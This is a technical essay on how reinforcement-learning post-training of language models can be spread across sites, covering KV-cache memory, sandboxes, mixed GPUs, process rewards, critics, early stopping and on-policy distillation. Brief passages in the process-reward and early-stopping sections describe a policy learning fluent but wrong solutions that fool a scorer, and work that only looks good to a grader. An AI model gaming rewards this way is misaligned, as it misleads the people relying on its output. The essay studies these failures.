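Many large models use only some of their weights for each token (a design called mixture of experts), but a site must hold all of them. The 4-bit version of a model like Kimi K2.5 takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A standard machine with eight of these GPUs would have about 140 gigabytes left. In a 16-bit format, the weights alone would fill 26 GPUs, so the site would need four such machines with fast links between them.

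The rest of the memory has to hold the KV caches, which grow with every token. For a standard design, the cache takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

for each token, where the 2 covers a key and a value, the two kinds of intermediate result that the model stores. Take an illustrative 8-billion-weight model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number. Each token needs about 0.15 megabytes, so a rollout of 32,000 tokens needs 4.7 gigabytes and one of 180,000 tokens needs 27. An 80-gigabyte GPU that holds the 16 gigabytes of weights has room for 13 of the shorter rollouts but only two of the longer ones. Some newer models store much less per token, which allows more rollouts per GPU.

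A site that can run the model may still run it inefficiently. On the assumptions used earlier for Beam, the GPUs sharing that model would need more than 6,000 simultaneous rollouts to keep their arithmetic units busy. If each rollout had a 4.7-gigabyte cache, the caches would fill about 350 GPUs. In practice, reading the caches would slow the GPUs long before the batch got that large, so developers use smaller batches. The calculation therefore gives a generous upper estimate of how big an efficient site must be.

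Agents also need sandboxes, or environments. Gao and colleagues found that each exchange between a model and its sandbox carried at most 2.7 megabytes, so bandwidth hardly matters. But a rollout can involve hundreds or thousands of exchanges, so delays add up. If the sandboxes were on another continent and each of 1,000 exchanges took an extra tenth of a second, the rollout would take 100 seconds longer. That would add about 1% to a two-hour task but nearly double a two-minute one, and the rollout's KV cache would occupy GPU memory during the delay.

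Starting the sandboxes can be a bigger problem. In a test with a coding task and an 8-billion-weight model, a normal training step took 366 seconds, 15% of which went to starting sandboxes. When some sandboxes failed, the average step time rose to 513 seconds. One cause of slow starts is that many sandboxes download their software at once and saturate the network. A generating site for coding agents therefore benefits from nearby ordinary servers that already store the software.

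### Different chips for reading and writing

Reading input (prefill) mostly needs fast arithmetic, while writing output (decoding) mostly needs memory bandwidth, so different GPUs suit different tasks.

Gao and colleagues compared two Nvidia GPUs made for the Chinese market, the H800 and the H20. The H20 is much slower at arithmetic but has faster memory and costs about a third as much. They tested two H800s against six H20s, which cost about the same in total.

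| | Two H800s | Six H20s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative cost | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 888 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 160 | 576 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 6.7 | 24 |

The first task was FrozenLake, a game with 20 to 100 turns in which the model spends much of its time reading. The H800s finished in 53% to 98% of the time the H20s took, depending on the batch size. On the second task, a set of math problems with fewer than five turns and long reasoning, the H20s finished in 49% to 79% of the time the H800s took. Both tests used an 8-billion-weight model with up to 32,000 tokens of context, so the numbers may differ for frontier models.

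A developer can use this difference without making any site larger. In a bigger test, Gao and colleagues assigned whole tasks to whichever GPUs suited them. A mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s cost about as much as 72 H800s but completed training steps 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast. It was also 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as 208 H20s. If each kind of GPU handles complete rollouts, the two kinds don't have to exchange data, so they could be in different cities. A site with only H20s could take the math problems.

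Splitting a single rollout between separate prefill and decoding machines needs more bandwidth, because the KV cache has to move from one to the other. The 4.7-gigabyte cache in the example would take almost four seconds to move at 10 gigabits per second, but about a tenth of a second at 400. Both kinds of machine should therefore be at the same site. In the tests on 32 GPUs, the split made rollouts only 3% to 5% faster for a model with 32 billion weights, all active, and 11% to 21% faster for a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size. A site too small for the split would lose some efficiency but could still take part.

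### Fourteen Macs

A 2026 run shows that a generating site can be small when the model is small. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi, 2026) describes how Pluralis, a decentralized-training company, trained an 8.3-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. Fourteen Macs in France, Switzerland, Ireland and Canada, connected over the ordinary internet, generated all the rollouts, and a single Nvidia B200 GPU updated the model's weights. Accuracy on questions held out from training rose from 29% to 63%.

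The model was 9 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so it fit on each Mac. The learner published a new version about every ten minutes, and the median update was 82 megabytes, with 0.55% of the weights changed. An update of that size takes about seven seconds to download on a 100-megabit connection, while the full model would take 12 minutes. A typical rollout was about two versions old when the learner used it, and more than half of that delay came from waiting and reuse at the learner. Fourteen Macs were enough to keep the B200 busy, although about half of each training batch was rollouts the learner had already used.

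Miahi is also the first author of the PULSE paper, so the run isn't an independent test of the method, but it does confirm that PULSE can work with consumer hardware. Using different chips and software for generation and learning made the mismatch in token probabilities worse. With identical weights, 6.5% of tokens fell outside the usual 20% clipping range, compared with 3.1% when a B200 did both jobs. Pluralis kept training stable by ignoring certain tokens whose probabilities differed too much.

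Longer tasks would have been difficult for the Macs. An M4 Pro, the reference machine for the run, generated 12.5 tokens per second for each of 16 simultaneous rollouts, and fewer with larger batches. At that speed, a rollout of 180,000 tokens would take four hours, even if the machine never slowed as the KV cache grew. Memory was also tight. Miahi's laptop, with 18 gigabytes, could run eight rollouts at once but crashed with 16.

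Miahi acknowledges that the method works only for models that fit on one Mac. The 4-bit version of a Kimi-sized model is about 55 times as large as the one in this run, and the first download alone would take 11 hours at 100 megabits per second. Volunteers with laptops can therefore help train small models but probably not frontier ones, unless several laptops can run one model together over fast links.

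Companies that rent out GPUs can easily meet a minimum of one or a few eight-GPU machines. Even if an efficient site needed 360 GPUs, enough to hold the model's weights and the 6,000 rollouts in the earlier estimate, the 8,576 GPUs that generated rollouts for Beam could have been spread over 23 sites. Larger models and longer tasks exclude the smallest contributors first. The minimum site would have to grow more than twentyfold before a run of that size had to generate all its rollouts on one campus.

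## Process rewards and critics

A run like Beam's needs thousands of generating GPUs partly because the learner gets so little information from each rollout. A coding agent may write 100,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail. This creates a credit problem, because GRPO gives every token the same advantage, regardless of which steps mattered. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent reproduces a bug and finds the faulty module but doesn't finish, while another browses unrelated files. Both score zero. Training on a failed rollout also discourages the useful steps in it, as Hu and colleagues point out.

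These errors average out over enough rollouts, since good steps appear more often in successful ones, but that takes a lot of generation. Developers can get more training signal from each rollout by scoring its steps, either with a fixed model or with a critic that trains alongside the policy. On-policy distillation goes further by having a teacher model score every token. If better scores reduce the number of rollouts a run needs, there is less generation to spread across sites.

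### Scoring steps with a fixed model

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a rollout. Developers usually train it before the RL run and then leave it unchanged. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, used one with 7 billion weights to help train a 1.5-billion-weight model in math. They put a marker after each step of a finished solution and ran the whole text through the scoring model once. The scoring model's output at each marker depends only on the text up to that point, so they used it as the score for that step. They combined the scores into one number per solution, with a penalty for abrupt swings, and added it to the usual advantage.

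Scoring can run anywhere, because it takes only a forward pass through a model that never needs new weights. If the scoring model were as large as the policy, scored every rollout and ran at the learner's utilization of 0.30, scoring would add about 17 units of time to the baseline's 120. The share of the run that can leave the learner's cluster would then rise from 83% to 85%.

Some scoring methods take more compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* notes that step scores may require several forward passes or a tree search. Other scoring models generate written reasoning before scoring a step, which makes scoring a form of generation that can also be spread across many sites.

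### Step scores at equal compute

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared several kinds of reward under the same compute budgets. They trained LoRA adapters for a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on math problems. The best run with a 7-billion-weight process reward model averaged 71.4% on two math tests, and the best run that rewarded only correct final answers averaged 70.8%, a difference of three problems out of 500. By their formula, running the reward model would take about 40% of the compute, so the benefit of scoring each step roughly offset the compute it used.

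Rezaei Ravari and colleagues got a better result: their model reached 74.9% on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, with eight rollouts per problem, against 69.7% for outcome-only training with 16. Those rollout counts leave out the compute used for scoring, which is large here. The scoring model needs 14 billion operations per token, more than the 12 billion needed to generate a token with the small policy and train on it. If all the rollouts are equally long and the developer discards none, eight scored rollouts take about 8% more operations than 16 unscored ones. Step scoring therefore raised accuracy by about five points with a similar amount of compute. At the baseline utilizations, the scored version would also take about 24% less accelerator time, because it does half as much generation, which is slow.

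*Back on Track* (2026) also found that step rewards led to higher reward in less time on the same GPUs, for code generation with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a much larger gap for a small model on grade-school math, with 63.7% accuracy using process rewards alone and 53.8% using outcome rewards alone. Those figures are not adjusted for compute.

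### Whether step scores can be trusted

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objection that process rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to exploit if badly designed. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe a model that had to maximize an expression in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal, reasoned neatly from there and answered 0.75, when the correct maximum is about 0.81. The scoring model gave this solution 0.736, well above the 0.643 average for wrong solutions to the problem. A policy trained on such scores can learn to write fluent but wrong solutions.

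They fix this by subtracting the average score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. This solution keeps a bonus of 0.093 for scoring above that average, but wrong solutions as a group gain nothing. The fix requires a reliable check of the final answer, which is available in math and much of coding.

Scoring models can now be trained with fewer and simpler labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on 3,200 solutions, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. The model judged each step and then the answer, but was rewarded only for judging the answer correctly. It scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in math solutions, ahead of every other trained process reward model in the comparison.

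Coding agents are harder to judge. Yao and colleagues used an existing critic, trained on other coding rollouts, to choose among eight partial attempts at fixing real software bugs. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chosen attempts succeeded 57.8% to 60.4% of the time, depending on how far along they were when the critic chose, compared with 58.6% for attempts chosen at random. A fixed scorer may be nearly useless on a model that behaves differently from the ones in its training data, and the policy's behavior changes throughout an RL run.

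### Critics and generalized advantage estimation

A critic that trains during the run can adapt as the policy changes, and it needs no labels for individual steps because it learns from final rewards. A step that raises the critic's prediction of the final reward was probably a good one.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) turns these predictions into advantages. Let V_t be the critic's prediction before step t, T the last step and R the final reward. The change at each step is

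δ_t = V_(t+1) − V_t, or R − V_T at the last step

and the advantage, calculated from the end of the rollout backward, is

A_t = δ_t + λ · A_(t+1)

with A_(T+1) set to zero. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later events count. (This leaves out a discount for delayed rewards, which language-model developers usually don't apply.) Most systems treat each token as a step, but three larger steps make the arithmetic easier to follow. In this invented example, a coding agent fails its task.

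| Step | Prediction before | Prediction or reward after | δ | A with λ = 1 | A with λ = 0.5 | A with λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduces the bug | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| Edits the wrong file | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Submits | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If half the rollouts in a group had succeeded, GRPO without the division would give all three steps −0.5. GAE assigns most of the negative advantage to the bad edit, and at λ = 0 it gives reproducing the bug a positive advantage.

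A low λ makes the advantage estimate depend heavily on the critic, so the critic's mistakes bias the update. A high λ makes it depend more on what happened later in the rollout, which is unbiased but noisy. With a fixed λ, the final reward has less weight in the first token's advantage as rollouts get longer. At λ = 0.99, that weight is only 0.004% for a 1,000-token rollout. Many developers therefore use λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the rollout's length. This keeps the weight near e^(−1/α), or about half when α is 1.5.

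GAE is also harder to game than a bonus for each step. The changes δ always add up to the final reward minus the first prediction, so undeserved credit at one step is subtracted at later steps.

Most open-source developers dropped critics after GRPO came out, because critics take up memory and were often unstable. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) traces part of the instability to avoidable choices, such as letting a critic predict rewards outside the possible range. Once these were corrected, training with a critic on one response per math problem matched or beat GRPO-style training on groups of 16 responses, in models with up to 30 billion weights. Both methods used the same total number of rollouts, but the comparison doesn't count the critic's compute.

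### Learning from single rollouts

With a critic, the developer no longer needs a group of attempts at each task. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2026, uses a trained critic in place of the group average. Its method, SAO, updates the critic twice for every policy update so that the critic's predictions keep up with the policy. It freezes the critic's attention layers because they had made training unstable. It also skips tool outputs when calculating advantages, because the policy didn't generate them.

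Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with SAO and using a Python tool, scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME. Trained with GRPO and the same correction for stale rollouts, it scored 93.5%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it scored 29.8% with SAO and 27.0% with GRPO. Replacing SAO's critic with a running average of each problem's recent rewards lowered the AIME score to 79.8%. Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion weights, so the method works far beyond laboratory scale.

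SAO used as many rollouts per update as GRPO, though. Both trained on batches of 128 rollouts, with SAO making one attempt at each of 128 tasks and GRPO making eight attempts at each of 16.

Training with a single rollout per problem doesn't always require a critic. Hu and colleagues used the batch average instead, as described earlier. *BASIS* (2026) estimates each rollout's baseline by pooling information across the batch. With half the training budget, it was competitive with methods that use eight rollouts per problem. A method like this reduces both generation and learning, so g stays about the same.

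### When a critic saves compute

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured the trade-off in GPU-hours. They compared GRPO with PPO, the older critic-based algorithm that GRPO simplified. Their analysis asks how closely an update points in the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a batch of B rollouts, this is about

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures the noise and c is the best alignment that any batch size could reach. A critic reduces the noise, but its errors can lower c. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.9 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 128 rollouts, the critic's update scores 0.41 and GRPO's 0.25. With 8,192, GRPO is slightly ahead, at 0.90 against 0.87.

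Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to carry out command-line tasks with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO with batches of 128 scored 33.8% and used 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. Training the critic beforehand took about another 50 GPU-hours, which brings PPO's total to about 140, still less than half of GRPO's. At batches of 2,048, the two methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. They ran each setting only once, so the exact batch size at which GRPO starts to use less compute is uncertain.

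Longer tasks should favor critics, because when there is only one final reward, the upper limit on the noise grows in proportion to the number of actions. In a simulated running task, GRPO's ν rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. Large developers can run big batches, which favors GRPO, but they are also moving to longer tasks, so either method could be cheaper for them.

### What a critic does to g

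Training a critic as large as the policy takes the same 6N operations per token as training the policy, including the forward pass that supplies the predictions for GAE. The critic therefore doubles the learner's work on each rollout. The table illustrates this for the baseline, with time in the same units as before.

| Change | Generation | Policy training | Critic training | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
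| None (baseline) | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Critic added, same rollouts | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Critic added, half as many rollouts generated and trained on | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Critic added, half as many generated, same number trained on | 50 | 20 | 20 | 0.56 |
| The same, with two critic updates per policy update | 50 | 20 | 40 | 0.45 |

Halving the rollouts has no effect on g if the developer also trains on half as many. The critic alone lowers g to 0.71. With both changes, the learner has as much work as in the baseline, and the run needs half as many generating GPUs.

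Generation's share, g, falls further if the saving comes from discarding fewer rollouts. GRPO can't learn from a group in which every rollout failed, but a critic gives a useful advantage to any rollout whose result differs from the critic's prediction. A developer might then generate half as many rollouts and still train on the same number, which would lower g to 0.56.

Measurements by Wei and colleagues suggest a similar effect. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in their command-line tasks. If PPO generated as much text as GRPO at the largest batch size, its higher total GPU-hours imply a g of roughly 0.57 to 0.66. The drop is partly because their GRPO runs skipped training on groups with identical rewards, while PPO trained on everything.

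Critic training is tightly coupled, but it doesn't have to share a cluster with policy training. The critic takes in finished rollouts and rewards and returns only one number per token. A developer could put the two in separate data centers, which would add a short delay before each update. In the row where g is 0.56, neither cluster would then need more than 20 of the 90 units, so the run could be 4.5 times the size of its largest cluster instead of 2.25 times. This wouldn't work if the critic shared most of its weights with the policy.

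### Branching from intermediate states

A developer can also find out which steps mattered by generating new continuations from points partway through a rollout. If most continuations started just before an edit succeed and few started just after it do, the edit was probably a mistake. This replaces part of what a critic does, using extra generation instead of extra training.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) starts with four rollouts per problem and adds two new continuations to each, for 12 scored rollouts. The generator reuses the KV cache for the shared beginnings and generates only the continuations. If the forks come halfway through on average, the 12 rollouts require generating as many tokens as eight separate ones. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), branching used 0.249 to 0.338 billion tokens, 16% to 38% fewer than the 0.403 billion used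 by ordinary GRPO.

The effect on g depends on whether the learner processes the shared text more than once. If it processes all 12 rollouts in full while the generator writes only eight rollouts' worth, k falls by a third and g drops from 0.83 to 0.77. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) describes how a learner can process each shared beginning once, which would keep g near 0.83. Branches from one rollout should stay at one site because they need the same KV cache and, for agents, a copy of the same sandbox. Different tasks can go to different sites.

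### Stopping rollouts early

Stopping a rollout that is clearly going to fail saves the rest of its generation. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks, using a small model to predict each unfinished rollout's chance of success by comparing it with earlier successes and failures at the same task. When that chance rises above a threshold or falls below one minus the threshold, the system stops the rollout and uses the predicted result as its reward. With a strict threshold of 0.8 and a quarter of each group always running to the end, this saved 10.1% of the compute with a success rate of 35.6%, about the same as standard GRPO's 35.0%. A more aggressive version saved 47.3%, but its success rate was 31.9%.

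Yao and colleagues stopped every rollout at a fixed turn and had a language model grade the unfinished work against a checklist for that task. The 9-billion-parameter coding model they trained this way solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% when trained with complete rollouts and real tests. Training used 52.7% fewer tokens, counting the grader's tokens but not the complete rollouts needed to write the checklists. The grades agreed with the real test results on only 60% to 65% of pairs, so a longer run might teach the model to produce work that only looks good to the grader.

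A simpler approach is to limit response length at first. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes DeepScaleR, a math model whose developers raised the limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. The run took about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at full length throughout.

Many failures come too late for early stopping to save much computation. In the airline customer-service tasks of *RTPO* (2026), 60% of the main rollouts failed, but only 7% of all rollouts had failed by the end of the first turn and 29% by the end of the third. Some agents that go wrong early might also recover, and stopping them would keep those recoveries out of the training data.

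Early stopping lowers g most when it removes generation that the learner would not have used. If a developer stopped every rollout it was going to discard at the halfway point, k would fall from 2.5 to 1.75 and g from 0.83 to 0.78. When the learner also trains on the shortened rollouts, as in *Divergent Paths*, the learner does less work too, so g changes less. The generating sites need access to the model that makes the predictions. A fixed model is easy to copy to each site, but if the developer uses the learner's critic, its updated weights have to be sent to the sites along with the policy's.

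## On-policy distillation

A critic has to learn which steps are good while the policy keeps changing. If another model already does the task well, a developer can have it score every token instead. This is called on-policy distillation, and the scoring model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, compares RL to playing chess and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation to playing with a coach who grades every move.

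Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote. The student learns what to do in situations the teacher gets into, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so the method still needs generation.

### The loss for one token

Training repeats three steps:

1. The student generates a rollout, as in RL.
2. The teacher processes the rollout in one forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. It writes nothing itself.
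3. The learner updates the student to reduce the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

If π is the student's probability for a token, q is the teacher's and h is the text so far, the loss at one position is

KL(π ‖ q) = Σ_v π(v | h) · log( π(v | h) / q(v | h) )

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. "Reverse" means that the student's probabilities weight the sum, so the loss mainly penalizes the student for favoring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

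In an invented example, the student is evaluating 5 + 2 × 3 and has written "we first". Only three next tokens are possible.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Contribution to the loss | Advantage if the student picks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| add | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.08 | −1.79 |
| multiply | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.29 | 0.98 |
| note | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is 0.78. Many developers look only at the token the student picked, rather than computing the whole sum, and use log(q/π) as its advantage in an ordinary RL update. Over many rollouts, these advantages average −0.78, so the method reduces the same loss, but with more noise.

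Scoring only the sampled token has another weakness. From a score of −1.79, the student can learn that "add" was a poor choice, but not which token would have been better. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the update then raises the student's scores for the other tokens in proportion to the probability it already gives them. If the student gives "multiply" almost no probability, the score for that token barely rises.

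Thinking Machines Lab judges each token only by the teacher's score for it, ignoring its effect on later tokens. In one example, the student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalized the phrases that began this faulty reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because the preceding text made that answer predictable.

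### What the savings count

The best-known figure, a tenfold saving over RL, comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary distillation, then trained one copy with RL and another with on-policy distillation.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
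| After RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation used far fewer GPU-hours and gave a better model. But that count covers only training after the shared starting point, so it excludes the compute used to produce the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab reports two sets of savings from on-policy distillation. The smaller set is relative to ordinary distillation and is measured in the operations needed to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70%. On-policy distillation needs 9 times fewer operations if the teacher's examples already exist, and 30 times fewer if the teacher has to write them. Both figures rely on extrapolation, because the company didn't run ordinary distillation all the way to 70%.

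The larger saving, 50 to 100 times, is relative to RL. The company trained a Qwen3 base model on math with RL, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 updates, while RL had taken 70. The rest of the saving came from smaller batches and shorter rollouts, which are enough when distillation scores every token.

This figure is the compute needed to repeat an RL run that has already succeeded. Adding the distillation to the original run makes the total 1% to 2% higher than RL alone. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that RL uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, while distillation only has to copy the one that RL found. The experiments with saved rollouts also supported this explanation.

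Distillation therefore saves compute when a developer can reuse a teacher, for example to train a smaller model or restore lost skills. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data, the model's instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model brought the score back to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

### Merging specialists

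In 2026, several large developers used on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. RL on many kinds of task at once can improve one skill at the expense of another. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, in which the developer makes several copies of one model and trains each with RL in a different domain. The specialists then become frozen teachers for another copy of the original model, and each of that copy's rollouts goes to the teacher for its domain.

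One study compared methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B in math, instruction following and software engineering. On a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 1, distillation scored 0.94 and mixed RL 0.88. The best method of merging the specialists' weights scored 0.86, fine-tuning on the specialists' rollouts 0.82, and RL on one domain after another 0.78.

Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights. The merged model scored 73.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, up from 67.8% before distillation and close to the coding specialist's 74.2%. On AIME 2025 it scored 94.1%, slightly above the math specialist. The loss in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds an ordinary outcome reward to the teacher's scores, so training can improve the student beyond its teachers.

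DeepSeek went further by dropping its earlier mixed RL stage and distilling more than ten specialists into one model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes distillation as the last stage of training. The teachers are checkpoints from earlier stages, and the aim is to recover skills that later stages had eroded. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models that use multi-teacher distillation. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging five experts, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven.

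Reflection made Beam by merging two expert models, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for conversation and safety. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the merged model scored higher than its teacher on one coding test (67.1% vs. 62.2%) and lower on another (40.2% vs. 43.4%).

### The compute in a distillation run

Since every token has its own score, there is no need to compare a group of rollouts for each prompt, or to discard groups in which all the rollouts succeeded or all failed. Z.ai, Motif's developers, and Ma and colleagues all generated one rollout per prompt, though Reflection used eight.

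The table illustrates the case of one rollout per prompt with nothing discarded, so k is 1. It assumes a teacher the same size as the student, the baseline utilizations of 0.05 for generation and 0.30 for learning, and a utilization of 0.30 for scoring.

| Work | Operations per token | Time | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation by the student | 2N | 40 | 60% |
| Scoring by the teacher | 2N | 6.7 | 10% |
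| Learning | 6N | 20 | 30% |

Generation's share falls from 0.83 in the baseline to 0.60. The drop in k from 2.5 to 1 would by itself lower it to 0.67, and the teacher's scoring accounts for the rest. If the teacher can be at another site too, only the learning has to stay in one cluster, and the run can be 3.3 times the size of that cluster. If the teacher has to be in the same cluster as the learner, the run can be 2.5 times the cluster's size.

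If the teacher had four times as many active weights, it would take 31% of the time, generation 46% and learning 23%. So g would fall below one half, but the share of work that could leave the learner's cluster would rise to 77%.

One timing suggests that 10% is reasonable for a modest-sized teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a step took 868 seconds with one 4-billion-weight teacher and 1,043 seconds with three frozen models totaling 16 billion weights. If scoring time is proportional to size, scoring with the single teacher took about 58 seconds, or 7% of the step. Generation took most of the step's time.

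Teachers also fit easily into an asynchronous run. Ma and colleagues ran each teacher as a separate service outside the training program and sent it every rollout as soon as the student finished generating it. Scoring overlapped with generating other rollouts and added almost no time. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a similar setup in which each teacher has its own server address. A teacher could run in another city if its scores are small enough to send.

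### How much data the scores take up

Scoring only the token the student picked takes one number per position. Full-vocabulary distillation sums over every possible token in the loss, so it needs the teacher's probability for each of them at every position. Sending the teacher's hidden state takes less data. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the model's last layer, the prediction head, converts into probabilities, and a learner with a copy of the teacher's prediction head can do the conversion itself.

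The table gives the data for a billion tokens, assuming a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and hidden states of 7,168 numbers, about the dimensions of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Each number takes 2 bytes, except the single score, which takes 4. Each entry in the list of 64 takes 6 bytes because it includes the token's identity.

| What the teacher sends | Bytes per token | Data for a billion tokens | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
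| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the picked token | 4 | 4 gigabytes | 0.3 seconds |
| Scores for the 64 likeliest tokens | 384 | 384 gigabytes | 31 seconds |
| Hidden states | 14,336 | 14 terabytes | 19 minutes |
| Full distributions | 260,000 | 260 terabytes | 5.8 hours |

Beam's distillation could use at most about a billion tokens in one update, from 4,096 rollouts of up to 256,000 tokens each. If the average rollout had 50,000 tokens, sending the hidden states for one update would take about four minutes at 100 gigabits per second and 39 minutes at 10. With an update every five minutes, the faster link could just keep up. Sending full distributions would take over an hour even on the faster link.

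DeepSeek chose full-vocabulary distillation because it found single-token scores noisy and often unstable. It keeps all the teachers' weights in central storage and loads each teacher when it has rollouts to score. The system saves the teacher's hidden states in a shared buffer rather than storing the full distributions, and the learner later passes them through that teacher's prediction head to recover the probabilities. A prediction head of the assumed size takes almost 2 gigabytes, so DeepSeek sorts the training data by teacher and holds only one head in GPU memory at a time.

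Reflection also sends hidden states. Its learner computes the loss for a small block of positions at a time, which avoids holding all the probabilities in memory. This took about as long as using single-token scores, so a developer whose teacher is already next to the learner has little reason to choose those scores for their smaller size.

It is less clear that full-distribution scores produce better students. Ma and colleagues found single-token scores sufficient when the teachers came from the same starting model as the student. They reached 0.94 on their scale with single-token scores and 0.91 with the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. Motif's developers chose single-token scores, although their software could use full distributions. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reduces the signal to +1 where the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the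 student does and −1 where it gives a lower one. The results were comparable to or better than those from reverse KL.

Distilling from only the teacher's likeliest tokens can work much worse where the teacher is uncertain. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) distilled an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model into one with 0.6 billion weights, using either full distributions or the 100 likeliest tokens. Where the teacher was fairly sure, the student's divergence from it was similar, 0.42 and 0.45. Where the teacher was uncertain, the divergence was 0.59 with full distributions and 4.03 with the truncated list. But in a separate test on fixed text, students of two Qwen3 teachers did slightly better with the 1,024 likeliest tokens than with the full vocabulary, while a Gemma student did clearly worse.

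Full scores therefore favor placing the teacher at the learner's site, at least when links are slower than 100 gigabits per second. The generators can stay at other sites because they still send only the text of their rollouts and a few numbers per token. In the illustration, moving the teacher brings 10% of the work back to the learner's site and leaves 60% free to run elsewhere.

### Old rollouts matter less

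*Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a frozen teacher's stored score for a token stays valid as the student trains, because neither the teacher nor the text before the token changes. With full-vocabulary scores, Reflection's learner recomputes the student's probabilities using the newest weights, so it corrects the student's remaining disagreement with the teacher and needs no importance weights for the tokens. However, the text before each token still comes from an older version of the student.

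*AsyncOPD* (2026) tested a system that runs generation, scoring and learning at the same time, on eight GPUs with students of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The system processed up to 2.7 times as much data as a synchronous version, and its most accurate students matched or beat those from the other schedules. The method also suits long tasks because the learner can train on part of a rollout without waiting for the outcome.

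Some researchers go further and stop refreshing the rollouts. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the starting model generates a fixed set of rollouts, which the teacher then scores. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) concludes that training on stored rollouts is often better. A developer using this method could generate all the rollouts in advance, at any site with a copy of the starting model, and would never have to send updated weights to those sites.

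Even ordinary distillation may sometimes be enough. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists stay close to the student. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned off-policy distillation matches the on-policy kind. At Reflection, however, the student's initial fine-tuning included rollouts from both experts but didn't recover their performance. On-policy distillation then closed most of the remaining gap.

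### Specialists at separate sites

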